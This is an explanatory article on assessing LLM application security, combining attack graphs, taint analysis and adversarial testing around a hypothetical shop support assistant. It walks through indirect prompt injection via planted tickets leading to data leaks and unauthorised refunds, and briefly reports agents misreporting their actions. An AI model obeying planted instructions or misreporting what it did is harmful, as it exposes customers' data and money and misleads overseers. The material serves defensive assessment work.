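# Combining attack-path analysis and adversarial testing in security assessments of LLM applications

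## How LLM applications are attacked and assessed

An LLM application consists of a large language model (LLM), which reads inputs and produces answers or actions, and the code, data, tools and permissions around it. Examples include customer-service chatbots, assistants that search company documents, and coding agents. Security assessors try to establish what an attacker could make such an application do and how hard that would be. They can use attack-path analysis, in which they study the design and code to deduce the routes open to an attacker, and adversarial testing, in which they attack the running application and record what happens. Combining the two methods is useful because each misses things that the other can find.

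### The parts of an LLM application

The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces more tokens. The sequence usually starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's message. Many applications are retrieval-augmented, meaning that the surrounding code searches a document store and copies the passages it finds into the model's input. Some also keep a memory, which is text from earlier conversations that the code adds to later inputs.

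Tools are functions that the model can request, such as a database lookup or an outgoing email. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, and ordinary code reads that text and runs the function with whatever permissions the developer has granted. Code can also block a request before the function runs, and much of an application's security depends on the checks the developer puts there. An application in which the model chooses and calls tools over several steps is an agent.

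Attacks on an LLM application can do more harm when it has memory or tools. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes how poisoned text can lie dormant in a memory or document store and return in a later session as trusted context. When the model can use tools, a small deviation in its output can lead to a data leak or a payment. The survey treats this as a case of the confused deputy, an old computer security problem in which an outsider induces a program to misuse its legitimate authority.

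The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect tools to a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. The project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it published the protocol's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

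Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the roles of hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user interacts with. It holds the full conversation, coordinates the model and enforces consent and security policy. Servers offer tools and data, and the host creates one client per server to carry messages. When the model requests a tool, the host passes the request through a client to the right server, which runs the function. The result then returns to the host and is added to the model's input. This last step deserves attention because the result may be text that somebody else wrote.

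This design leaves much of the security work to implementers. NSA guidance from May found that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those that include it often fail to separate permission to read from permission to change or delete. The protocol's July revision tightened the login steps, for instance by requiring clients to check which authorisation server issued a code before they redeem it. But a protocol cannot specify which customer may see which record, so the application's own code has to enforce those limits.

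### Why models mix up instructions and data

With a parameterised query, a developer sends the command and the user's text to the database engine separately, and the engine never runs the text as a command. LLMs have no equivalent separation. The system prompt, the user's question, the retrieved passages and the tool results all join one sequence. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that the model processes every token through the same attention mechanism (the operation that lets each token's representation draw on the others), with nothing built in to distinguish commands from other material. Developers do add labels and delimiters, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

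Prompt injection exploits this gap. Text from an untrusted party changes what the application does because the model treats the text as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in content that the application will read later, such as an email or a web page, and needs no access to the application. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's screening system to approve it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a user uses prompts to get a model to produce something its maker forbids. He warns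 that developers who confuse the two often dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured how well models keep the two apart when nobody is attacking. Each test item combined a task, such as classifying the sentiment of a passage, with the passage itself and a harmless unrelated request, such as saying what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", was unlikely to appear unless the model had obeyed the request. They ran each item twice, first with the request among the instructions and then with it inside the passage. Among items where the answer appeared in the first run, the separation score is the share where it did not appear in the second. No model they tested achieved high separation across the 9,160 items, and prompt engineering and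 fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are now two years old, so their scores should not be taken as estimates for current ones. The test remains useful because it shows that models can confuse instructions with data even without an attacker. In one of their examples, a simulated email client whose only task was to summarise messages sent a confirmation because a friendly email had asked for one.

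Better training might reduce the confusion. Whether it could ever remove it is a separate matter, which Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by independent researchers, try to settle with a proof. Suppose trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and a detector has to tell from the model's internal representations which is which. The lowest error it can reach is

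$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Any overlap means some error. A word such as "send" enters a standard model as the same vector whoever wrote it, so at the input the overlap is certain. For the deeper layers, where context has altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one, which makes the theorem weaker than its headline. It also concerns guarantees only and gives no rate at which attacks succeed. Its most useful part for an assessor may be the exemption: the result does not cover applications in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

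Some researchers are trying to change the model instead. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens, so that the same word has a different initial vector in a document than in an instruction. Its models scored better on the kind of separation that Zverev and colleagues measure. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* wraps instructions and data in labelled blocks and trains the model to act only on instructions that an explicit call names. Both methods require access to the model's internals or training. A developer who uses a hosted model through an API has neither, and has to assume that the model will follow some planted instructions.

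### A support assistant and three ways to attack it

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-support assistant that can search help articles and past customer tickets, read account records, send email to any address and issue refunds. Anyone can submit a ticket through a public form, including people who have never bought anything.

A source is a point where content that an attacker can influence enters the application, such as the ticket form or the chat window. A sink is an operation that can do harm if an attacker influences it. The possible sinks here are the outgoing email, the refund and the lookup of account records. An attack path is a sequence of steps from a source to a sink, with the conditions each step needs. It crosses a trust boundary, where content or requests pass from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one. Tickets cross a trust boundary when the search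 copies them into the model's input, and the model's tool requests cross another when the code acts on them.

Path A runs from a planted ticket through account records to an outgoing email. An outsider submits a ticket that contains instructions. Days later a customer asks about the same subject, and the search returns the ticket along with the help articles. The model follows the planted instructions, requests account records, and then requests an email sending them to the outsider's address. The attack fails unless the search returns the ticket, the model follows its instructions, the lookup tool releases the records in that session, and the email tool accepts an address unknown to the shop.

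Path B starts from the same kind of ticket but takes fewer steps, and it ends in a refund that nobody at the shop approved. The search returns the ticket, the model follows the instructions in it, and the refund tool pays out without a spending limit or a human check.

In path C, a chat user asks for another customer's record without planting any content beforehand. The model passes the account number to the lookup tool, and the code returns the record without checking the number against the identity of the logged-in user. This missing authorisation check is a fault much older than LLMs and would be just as serious behind a web form. Adding the check to the code would stop the attack, whereas telling the model in the system prompt to refuse such requests would only make it less reliable. Developers could repeat the mistake under the July MCP revision. Since the protocol no longer keeps sessions,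 Model Context Protocol recommends that servers that need continuity issue a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. A server that accepts a handle without checking whose it is would be open to the same attack.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls three capabilities the "lethal trifecta" because together they let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. In Path A, the account records are the private data, the tickets are the untrusted content, and the email tool can send data out. Removing the email tool would not be enough if the assistant could still load an image from an outside address or show the user a link, because either address can carry data. According to Willison, vendors who fixed such flaws in their own products usually did so by blocking the route for sending data out.

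The trifecta arises from a combination of tools, so nobody can find it by inspecting each tool separately. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) write that a tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. If a shop adds an email tool to a read-only assistant, it creates path A without changing the search or lookup tools. MCP servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, but the maintainers say these labels are only hints. A dishonest server can mislabel its tools, so a guarantee has to come from network controls or sandboxing.

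Path B causes harm without the full trifecta. Because the loss is money, the attacker doesn't need to read private data or send any data out. An assessor who looked only for the trifecta would pass an assistant that had just ticket search and refunds. Willison (2025), in *MCP Colors*, recommends a scheme by Tim Kellogg that catches this case. It marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions, as ticket search does, and blue if it performs a critical action, such as a refund. The scheme keeps red and blue tools from mixing.

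David C favours a related rule, taken from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes content from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule is safe for the support assistant but rather limiting. Once an outsider's ticket is in the input, the assistant could no longer read accounts or pay refunds, and reading tickets is a large part of its job. Most real designs will use a looser rule, so someone has to assess the remaining risk.

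### From attack paths to a combined programme

Static analysis examines code, configuration or design without running the application, while dynamic testing observes the application as it runs. On the support assistant, static analysis can establish that ticket text reaches the model and that the email tool accepts any address, but it cannot establish how often the model will follow instructions planted in a ticket. Dynamic testing can estimate that rate, but only for the attacks tried. Path C is easier to assess because reading a few lines of code may show whether it exists, and a test with two customer accounts confirms the finding.

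Agents make both attack-path analysis and adversarial testing harder because the model picks the tools while it runs. Invariant Labs (2025), a research group inside the security vendor Snyk, point out that an analyst has to consider every possible subset of the tools. Four tools have 16 subsets and twenty have more than a million, even ignoring the order of the calls. Their method, toxic flow analysis, uses static information and data from running agents to model the possible sequences of tool calls and flag the ones that could end in a violation. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) describes the flagged paths as candidates for further investigation, which seems right.

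Shared vocabularies help assessors name what they find. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes ranked lists of common risks in LLM applications and in agentic applications. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. These resources classify risks but do not measure the security of any particular application.

A combined programme has four parts (path analysis, adversarial testing, hardening and buyer-facing evidence) and depends on what they pass to one another. The analysts should give the testers a list of paths, often joined into an attack graph that shows which conditions several paths share. The list should include each path's source, sink and conditions, and the event that would count as success. For path A, that event might be an email with another customer's data arriving at an address the testers control. Without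 a definition of success, a tester can easily score an odd chat answer as a breach.

Testers should give the developers the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the stated harm, and also report how far each attempt got. If the model requests the email and the code rejects the address, the data stays in the system, but the model has still followed a stranger's instructions, and path B may be unprotected. A suspected weakness becomes a validated vulnerability once someone shows that it causes a stated security violation in a running system. Testers will also find routes that the analysts missed, and those should be added to the list.

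Hardening means changing the application so that attack paths disappear, become harder to complete or do less damage. The developers should record which condition each change is supposed to remove. For example, a fixed list of email recipients removes one condition of path A but does not affect path B. The testers can use this record to target their repeat tests, including adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to the new defence. The analysts also need the record because a new filter or approval step is new code and may create a new attack path.

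Buyer-facing evidence covers the reports, certificates, questionnaires and test results that a seller gives a customer. Whoever writes it needs to know which version the testers attacked, which paths they covered and left out, the results before and after hardening, and what risk remains. The analysts also need to know what the seller has promised. If the shop's supplier promises that no customer can see another customer's records, the analysts should add that to their list of claims to break. On this assistant, that promise fails at path C until somebody adds the check.

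## What can be deduced from design and code

Reading the support assistant's code is enough to find the missing check behind path C. Path A is harder to spot because it runs through several components, each of which may look reasonable to the person who wrote it. Researchers have built programs that search for such paths, some using a description of the system or a list of its tools and others using the source code.

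### Attack graphs and MulVAL

Network defenders drew attack graphs long before LLM applications existed. An attack graph records the conditions required for each step of an attack. For example, an intruder might break into a web server, use it to reach a file server, and change a program there that an employee later runs. MulVAL, an open-source tool that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel presented in 2005, derives the graph by logical deduction.

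The analyst gives MulVAL facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. The facts describe the connections between machines, the security policy and the known vulnerabilities. A rule has the form

$$L_0 \text{ :- } L_1, \ldots, L_n$$

and means that $L_0$ holds whenever $L_1$ to $L_n$ all hold. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, who extended MulVAL to LLM agents, illustrate this with file permissions: if a user owns a file, and the file's owner may write to it, then the user may write to it. In effect, MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, treats each conclusion as a new fact, and continues until nothing more follows. When a conclusion is something an attacker wants, the chain of rules behind it is an attack path.

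A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, but one applicable rule is enough to reach a goal. For the support assistant, "an outsider receives account records" would be a goal. One rule could reach it through the email tool, and another through a link that carries the data. If a developer restricts email recipients, the email rule no longer applies, but the graph shows that the goal is still reachable through the link.

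Each node in a MulVAL graph stands for a single fact, rule or goal. An alternative design, the state graph, has a node for every state of the whole system. Ten true-or-false conditions allow 1,024 states, so state graphs quickly become unmanageable on large networks.

### Attack graphs for agents

ATAG adds facts and rules for applications in which several agents pass work to one another. Some facts describe the application: which agents take the user's input and produce the output, which tools each agent can run, how the agents exchange data, and which outside services they contact. Others describe weaknesses: which model each agent uses, which attacks are known to work on that model, and which guardrails the agent lacks.

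ATAG uses the following rule to conclude that an agent is open to prompt injection. The underscores stand for values that the rule ignores.

```
vulnerableToPromptInjection(Agent) :-
    inputAgent(Agent),
    vulExists(LLM, 'Malicious_Link_Injection', 'LLM_Jailbreak', _, _),
    llmEngine(Agent, LLM),
    missingGuardrail(Agent, 'inputSanitization').
```

One rule applies only if an agent takes user input, runs on a model with a recorded weakness to malicious links, and has no input sanitiser. Further rules build on its conclusion. In a trip planner that Gandhi and colleagues used as a test case, an attacker who injects instructions into the agent that picks the city can get the next agent to fetch a malicious page. A third agent then puts false information from that page into the traveller's itinerary.

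The guardrail condition is either true or false. If the developers added a sanitiser, the analyst would delete the `missingGuardrail` fact and every path that depends on it would disappear from the graph, even if the sanitiser blocked only half of the attacks.

The known attacks come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues compiled because they found no standard catalogue of LLM vulnerabilities. It has 44 records for 37 model versions, taken from three papers and the team's own attacks. Each record gives the model, the technique, the kind of tools the model had, the effect and, where known, the attack success rate. Coverage is thin, with only one record each for at least 30 of the versions. The trip planner chain needs three different records for the model its agents share. If developers built the same planner on one of those 30 versions, ATAG would find no such path, only because nobody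 had entered all the required attacks.

ATAG lists the paths by starting from every rule that needs no earlier attack step. It extends each path with a rule that uses the path's last conclusion, and if several rules do, it copies the path for each one. A path ends when no rule uses its last conclusion. ATAG then sorts the paths by a risk score.

### Scoring path A

ATAG scores an agent by multiplying the number of its interactions with other agents by the attack success rate from the database. The number of interactions serves as a rough measure of how much harm a compromise could do. The support assistant is a single agent, so it would score zero. Suppose the shop split it into three agents that handle search, accounts and email in turn, each with an attack success rate of 0.4. The accounts agent interacts with both of the others and would score 0.8, while the email agent interacts only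 with the accounts agent and would score 0.4. Yet only the email agent can send records to an outsider, so the number of interactions is a poor measure of potential harm.

For a path, ATAG multiplies the scores of everything that a rule needs, and then multiplies the result by a weight for the rule itself. If several rules reach the same goal, the goal takes the highest score. With $w$ for the weight of a rule and $r$ for a score,

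$$r(\text{goal}) = \max_{\text{rules}} \Big( w \prod_i r(\text{input}_i) \Big).$$

Here is path A with invented numbers and all weights set to 1. The search returns the planted ticket in half of the relevant sessions. With the ticket in its input, the model requests the account records 40% of the time and an email to the outsider 50% of the time. The lookup tool always releases the records and the email tool always accepts the address, so those conditions count as 1. The score is

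$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.10.$$

If the model put the data into a link 20% of the time, that route would score 0.04, and the goal's score would stay at the higher value of 0.10. Limiting email to a fixed list of recipients would lower the goal's score to 0.04.

The multiplication is correct only if each number is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have succeeded, which separate tests of single attacks do not measure. If the 40% and the 50% came from separate tests, the model might do both things in as many as 40% of the sessions that contain the ticket or in none of them, depending on how much the two sets of sessions overlap. The true figure for path A could therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 0.20. The upper half of that range seems more likely, since a model that has followed the ticket's instructions once will probably do so again. The same problem applies to ATAG's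 test applications, where every agent runs on GPT-4o-mini and a text that works on one agent has a good chance of working on the next.

ATAG's scoring can also count one step several times. Gandhi and colleagues' second test case is an email responder in which an orchestrator agent hands work to agents that fetch, sort and answer messages. Their data-leakage rules use one attack, which they call context ignoring, against three of these agents. The final goal depends on several earlier conclusions that share the same first steps, and the formula multiplies in the scores for those steps each time. If the attack's success rate is $c$, the final score contains $c^7$, although the attack has to succeed only three times. With $c = 0.8$, that factor is 0.21, whereas counting each success once would give 0.51, so a path looks safer the more often its branches share a step.

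The success rates come from other systems. One record gives 64% for an attack that poisons a document store, measured on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. That number depended on the experiment's documents, prompt and search method, all of which differ from the support assistant's. Another record, for an attack that Gandhi and colleagues ran on their own email responder, has no success rate. An assessor could reasonably use the scores to decide which paths to test first, but should not present them to a buyer as probabilities.

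Gandhi and colleagues evaluated ATAG only on the trip planner and the email responder. They devised the attacks on both applications and wrote the rules that describe those attacks. They report that ATAG captured every attack they had demonstrated, which confirms that the rules can represent attacks the team already knew about. This result does not measure how many unknown paths ATAG would find. They give no risk scores for either application.

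The email responder also shows that a graph can identify the right goal but the wrong route to it. In the attack, a hostile email arrives through the agent that fetches messages, whereas the graph starts with prompt injection of the orchestrator, which takes the user's request. If a developer added a sanitiser that checked only the user's request, the analyst could delete the orchestrator's `missingGuardrail` fact, and every path would disappear from the graph even though hostile emails would still arrive.

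### Toxic flow analysis

Toxic flow analysis needs much less preparation than ATAG because it has no database of attacks. Invariant Labs released a preview in July 2025 as part of MCP-scan, a program that scans the MCP servers and tools installed on a machine. The analysis uses properties of each tool, such as how far to trust its content, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out, to decide which sequences of tool calls are dangerous. It then scores each dangerous sequence. Invariant Labs' main example is an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, in which text planted in an issue led the agent to leak data from a private repository.

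An analyst could label the support assistant's tools by hand:

| Tool | Returns text an outsider could have written | Returns private data | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Yes, in tickets | Yes, in other customers' tickets | No |
| Account lookup | Possibly, in fields that customers fill in | Yes | No |
| Email | No | No | Yes |
| Refund | No | No | No |

Path A is the sequence of search, account lookup and email. The table also shows a shorter path: search followed by email is enough to leak private data, because past tickets contain other customers' messages. A stricter lookup tool would not prevent this leak. An analyst who thought of tickets only as a place to plant instructions could easily miss the shorter path.

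Path B does not appear because these labels only cover leaks, but the red and blue scheme that Willison recommends would catch it. Path C does not appear either, because account lookup has the same labels whether or not its code checks the account number against the logged-in user. Finding a missing check requires reading the code.

The results depend on correct labels. If somebody marks the ticket search as trusted because it is an internal tool, the report will omit both leaks.

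Invariant Labs is part of a company that sells security tools, so it has a commercial interest in toxic flow analysis. It calls the method the first principled approach to reducing the attack surface of AI applications, but its announcement gives no detection or false alarm rate. Customers should ask for independent accuracy figures before relying on a clean scan.

### Taint analysis and the model in the middle

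Taint analysis marks data in source code as tainted if it comes from an untrusted source, then follows it through the program to see whether it can reach a dangerous sink without passing through an effective sanitiser. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) explains that the analysis tracks assignments, function arguments, return values, and operations that make new values from tainted ones, such as joining two strings. If text from a web form ends up in a command that the server runs, taint analysis can show every step in between.

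For library functions whose code it does not read, the analyser relies on hand-written summaries of how taint passes through a call. If a function has no summary, the analyser treats it as passing on no taint. This keeps the analysis fast and reduces false alarms, but a clean result may come from a missing summary. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) sets out the stricter standard needed to prove safety, which is that the analysis must include every flow that could happen, even if it also includes some that cannot. It proposes having an LLM draft the missing summaries and using conventional program analysis to prove that each draft leaves out no possible flow.

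Calls to a language model are particularly hard to analyse. The program sends text to the model, usually over a network, and gets text back. An analyser with no summary for the call loses track of the data there and misses path A. If the summary marks all of the model's output as tainted, the analyser follows that output into every tool it can select, and reports path A along with every harmless use of the same tools. The model picks the next tool at run time, so the code doesn't show the connection between reading a ticket and sending an email.

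Psalm, an analyser for PHP code, handles this by treating the prompt as the sink. Its *TaintedLlmPrompt* warning appears whenever user-controlled input can reach the prompt. User input reaches the prompt in every chatbot, so on the support assistant the warning would be correct but of little help. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) is more selective. It tries to predict, for each piece of text the program inserts into a prompt, whether the content can pass through the model and reach a dangerous operation.

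MCP servers need analysis in both directions because a model's arguments can reach a dangerous operation on the server, and text that the server fetches from outside can enter the model's input. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes MCP-BiFlow, a taint analyser that follows both routes. It found 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers across 15,452 repositories. That is well under one server per hundred repositories, but the count includes only paths that this analyser could detect.

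### Four analysers compared

Four research tools differ in how they handle the model in the middle of the data flow. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) examines each function separately and also checks configuration files. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts tracing at the model's output, which it treats as a new source. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) starts from the dangerous operations and collects evidence about what could influence each one. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) traces influence through recordings of what an agent did, rather than trying to predict the model's choices from code.

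| Work | How it treats the model | Test material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Model output and tool arguments are untrusted, within one function | 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, assembled by the team | 40 found, 6 false alarms |
| He and colleagues | Output is untrusted unless the prompt is fixed text | 35 known vulnerabilities | 27 found |
| Cui | Inputs to agent-facing functions are possible sources | 67 repositories | 23,866 sensitive operations, 41% with evidence that a source could influence them |
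| Cai and colleagues | Influence is inferred from a recorded run | 400 scenarios built by the team | 93.5% of real influences found; 92.1% of alarms correct |

The last column doesn't rank the tools, because each team measured something different.

Agent Audit would not find path A by following data, because it does not track data between functions and the path runs through at least three. Its configuration checks might still help, since they flag servers with overly broad file access, missing authentication or exposed passwords. Agent Audit would probably miss path C too. The lookup tool could pass the account number to the database through a parameterised query, which Agent Audit treats as a sign of safety. The query would be safe from injection but would still return the wrong customer's record. The flaw in path C is a missing check, whereas taint analysis looks for data that reaches a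 place it should not.

Agent Audit also ranks its findings by confidence. A suspicious flow inside a tool function starts at 0.90. If the code appears to sanitise the data, Agent Audit multiplies the confidence by 0.20, and it suppresses any finding below 0.30. One sanitising call therefore lowers the confidence to 0.18 and removes the finding from the report, unless another adjustment raises it. Agent Audit counts Python's `isinstance()` as a sanitiser, but that function only checks a value's type, so it can confirm that an email address is a string without establishing whose address it is.

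Agent Audit's benchmark result is good, but much of its lead over Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, comes from looking for things that Semgrep's rules mostly leave out. Of the 42 vulnerabilities in the benchmark, 10 concern MCP configuration and 12 concern exposed credentials. Semgrep found none of the configuration vulnerabilities, one of the exposed credentials, and nine of the remaining 20. Agent Audit's extra coverage is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the tool follows data better than Semgrep. Zhang and colleagues' figures for another scanner, Bandit, contain an error, since the 11 vulnerabilities found and 26 missed add up to 37 instead of 42.

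TaintP2X is better suited to path A because it follows data across functions. He and colleagues listed 97 functions through which programs commonly call a model, and used an LLM to recognise the wrappers that developers write around them. They also listed 236 sinks for actions such as running code, opening files and making network requests. TaintP2X traces data forward from the model calls and backward from the sinks, and looks for places where the traces meet. It could find a route from the model's output to an outgoing email if the shop's email function were on the list of sinks. The shop's refund function would not be on that list until someone added it.

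He and colleagues also ran TaintP2X on 4,772 public repositories, which represent everyday use better than a set of known vulnerabilities does. It initially reported 263 paths, of which they judged 95 real. They then had an LLM discard paths with fixed prompts or effective sanitisers. That left 114 paths, 78 of them real, so the share of correct reports rose from 36% to 68%. The filter seems to have removed some real paths too, though the paper reports only four as missed. The paper's headline total of 101 paths also does not match the 114 in its table. The team submitted 40 issues to developers, who confirmed seven and had fixed five. The other 33 may include real flaws that developers had not confirmed, so 7 in 40 is not an accuracy rate.

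Two of the flaws they examined closely show that a sanitiser can be present in the code and still fail. In a component of ComfyUI, a visual tool for building AI workflows, the list of operations forbidden in model-written code was incomplete. gpt-engineer, a coding tool, checked a file's location before working out where the path actually led. In both cases the team ran the attack and wrote a file outside the permitted area, which turned a static finding into a validated vulnerability.

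Cui deliberately makes weaker claims. His tool, AgentSecGraph, draws a small graph around each sensitive operation, with edges such as "may depend on" and "may guard". If a constant overwrites a tool's input before a command runs, the tool removes the dependency, and if an allowlist restricts the command, it records a possible guard. Analyzing the whole corpus took 51 minutes on a laptop. The tool found evidence of a source for 84% of operations that write files but only 11% of calls to external tools, and it recovered no explicit information about privileges. These gaps matter for the support assistant, where external tool calls are the main concern and path C depends on privileges. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

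### Tracing influence through recorded runs

Cai and colleagues describe three ways in which untrusted text can influence an agent. The text, or a paraphrase of it, can appear in a tool call. It can change which tool the agent calls without appearing in the call itself. Or it can be stored and affect a later session. Path A can combine all three. The outsider's address appears in the email request, the ticket causes the model to send the email, and days may pass before a customer's question leads the agent to retrieve the ticket.

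Their tool, NeuroTaint, records where each piece of text came from and keeps that information when the agent saves text to memory. When the agent calls a sensitive tool, NeuroTaint compares the arguments with the untrusted text, first looking for exact matches and then for similar meaning. If nothing matches, it asks an LLM to judge whether the agent would have made the same call had the untrusted text been replaced with something neutral. The judge predicts this without rerunning the session, and the confidence given is its own estimate.

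On Cai and colleagues' benchmark, NeuroTaint did far better than FIDES, a system that labels data by how trustworthy it is and applies rules to an agent's tool calls. FIDES raised an alarm in 54% of the scenarios with real influence and 53% of those without, so its alarms were almost uninformative. But the team designed the benchmark around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for. On two older public benchmarks, which only test whether an agent behaved unsafely, the two systems scored almost the same. The evidence suggests that NeuroTaint is better at explaining where an action came from, but does not show that it catches more dangerous actions.

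NeuroTaint's results also depended heavily on the model that ran the agent. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6, the share of influences that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They think the stronger model often refused to act on the planted text, so many runs had no influence to find, although the benchmark still counted those scenarios as positive. The figure cannot serve as an attack success rate because it mixes the agent's behaviour with the detector's. The drop is still a reason to distrust ATAG's borrowed rates, because the same scenarios seem to have played out quite differently with a different model.

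### When a missing path is reassuring

An analyst can draw a firm conclusion from a missing path by assuming that, once an outsider's text is in the input, the model may request any tool with any arguments. The analyst then checks what the surrounding code would allow. If the email tool sends messages only to the logged-in customer's registered address, path A cannot deliver records to an outsider by email, whatever the model requests. This conclusion does not depend on how often attacks succeed in testing, and it still holds if the model is replaced.

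Such deductions depend on a complete description of the system. Restricting email to the registered address offers little protection if another tool lets the model change that address. Data might also leave when the chat window loads images from outside addresses, or in a free-text note sent with a refund to the recipient's bank. The analyst has to find every such route, and search again whenever somebody adds a tool. This is realistic for a small assistant with a few tools. For a coding agent that can run arbitrary commands, the list of routes has no obvious end, so failing to find a path is very weak evidence that the system is safe unless a sandbox shortens the list.

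Assuming the worst also produces many paths that no attacker could use. Cui tried to reproduce some of the sensitive behaviours in his corpus and confirmed 22 of them in 13 repositories. Only one met his criteria for a vulnerability, and another was awaiting disclosure. In the other 20, the agent could reach the sensitive operation, but checks or limits on its use meant that the behaviour did not qualify as a vulnerability under the conditions he tested. An assessor who reported all 22 as vulnerabilities would therefore have been wrong about most of them. Cui did not choose the 22 at random, so they can't be used to estimate what share of such paths are dangerous.

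For each remaining path, the analyst can mark the conditions already confirmed by reading the code. For path A, the testers still need to check whether the search returns the planted ticket and measure how often the model then follows its instructions.

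## What attacks on the running application measure

Testers plant a ticket in a working copy of the assistant and record what happens, to answer questions about path A that they cannot answer by reading the code.

### One test of path A from start to finish

The testers begin by writing down the attacker's goal, which is to have another customer's record emailed to an address the attacker controls. They also write down the attacker's access. An outsider can fill in the public ticket form but cannot read the system prompt or write to the document store. Testers who give themselves either kind of extra access will learn something about the worst case, but their result will apply to an attacker with more access than the one in path A.

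The delivery channel matters for the same reason. If the testers paste the planted text into the chat window, they are testing direct prompt injection, and they skip the form, the search and any cleaning that the code applies to new tickets.

In the working copy, the testers create fictional customers and put a unique string in each one's record. They submit the ticket, wait until the search index includes it, then log in as one of these customers and ask about the same subject. Each attempt needs a new session because an assistant with memory might carry something over from the previous attempt.

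Suppose they run 100 sessions and see the rates assumed for path A earlier:

| Step | Sessions | Where the testers look |
|---|---|---|
| Search returns the planted ticket | 50 | Search log |
| Model requests account records | 20 | Tool-call log |
| Model requests an email to the outsider | 10 | Tool-call log |
| Email with another customer's string arrives | 10 | Test mailbox |

The attack success rate is 10%, and judging success takes no interpretation because it only requires checking whether the string is in the mailbox. Unlike the earlier score of 0.10, this figure comes from sessions that each ran the whole path, so it requires no assumption about how the steps are linked. The intermediate counts are also worth keeping. If the developers restrict email to known addresses, the count in the last row should fall to zero, while the count in the third may stay at 10.

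Some tools are too dangerous to run during a test. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, replaces every tool with a mock that records the model's choice of tool, the arguments and the final action, so no live network is changed. A mock email tool on the support assistant would have recorded ten requests but could not have shown whether the real mail service would accept the address.

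### Harmful text and harmful actions

Scoring only the assistant's replies can give the wrong result for an attack. The assistant might tell a customer that it has emailed their records when it never called the email tool, or it might send the records to an outsider and then answer the customer's question normally.

The second case is the subject of *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a paper about a large public competition. Users tend to see only an agent's final response, so an attack can carry out a harmful action without leaving any sign of it in that response. An agent's own account of its behaviour is no more reliable. The testers in Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* relied on server logs because assistants had misreported their actions in two earlier tests.

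The security company Zscaler tested its own agent with 26 models on websites that attackers had built to mislead AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, four models made a fraudulent payment. On another site, two models wrongly rated a fake cryptocurrency service as legitimate, though none did so when given the genuine site for comparison. Reporting these results as six failures would hide the fact that a fraudulent payment does damage at once, while a wrong rating does damage only if somebody acts on it.

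Sometimes the application's reply is itself the harm. In path C, the breach is complete once another customer's record appears in the chat window, and a program can check the reply for that customer's string. No simple program can detect whether a reply is abusive or gives dangerous advice, so testers often use a judge model, an LLM that classifies the attack as successful or failed based on the exchange.

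### How far to trust a judge model

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, compared two designs for connecting tools to an agent over 3,250 attack cases. They used the model DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and checked it against human experts on 300 cases. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judge and the humans agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. The correction is needed because two raters who each mark a random 90% of attacks as failures will agree 82% of the time without reading anything. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gasmi and colleagues got 0.84, and the judge was more conservative than the humans in borderline cases.

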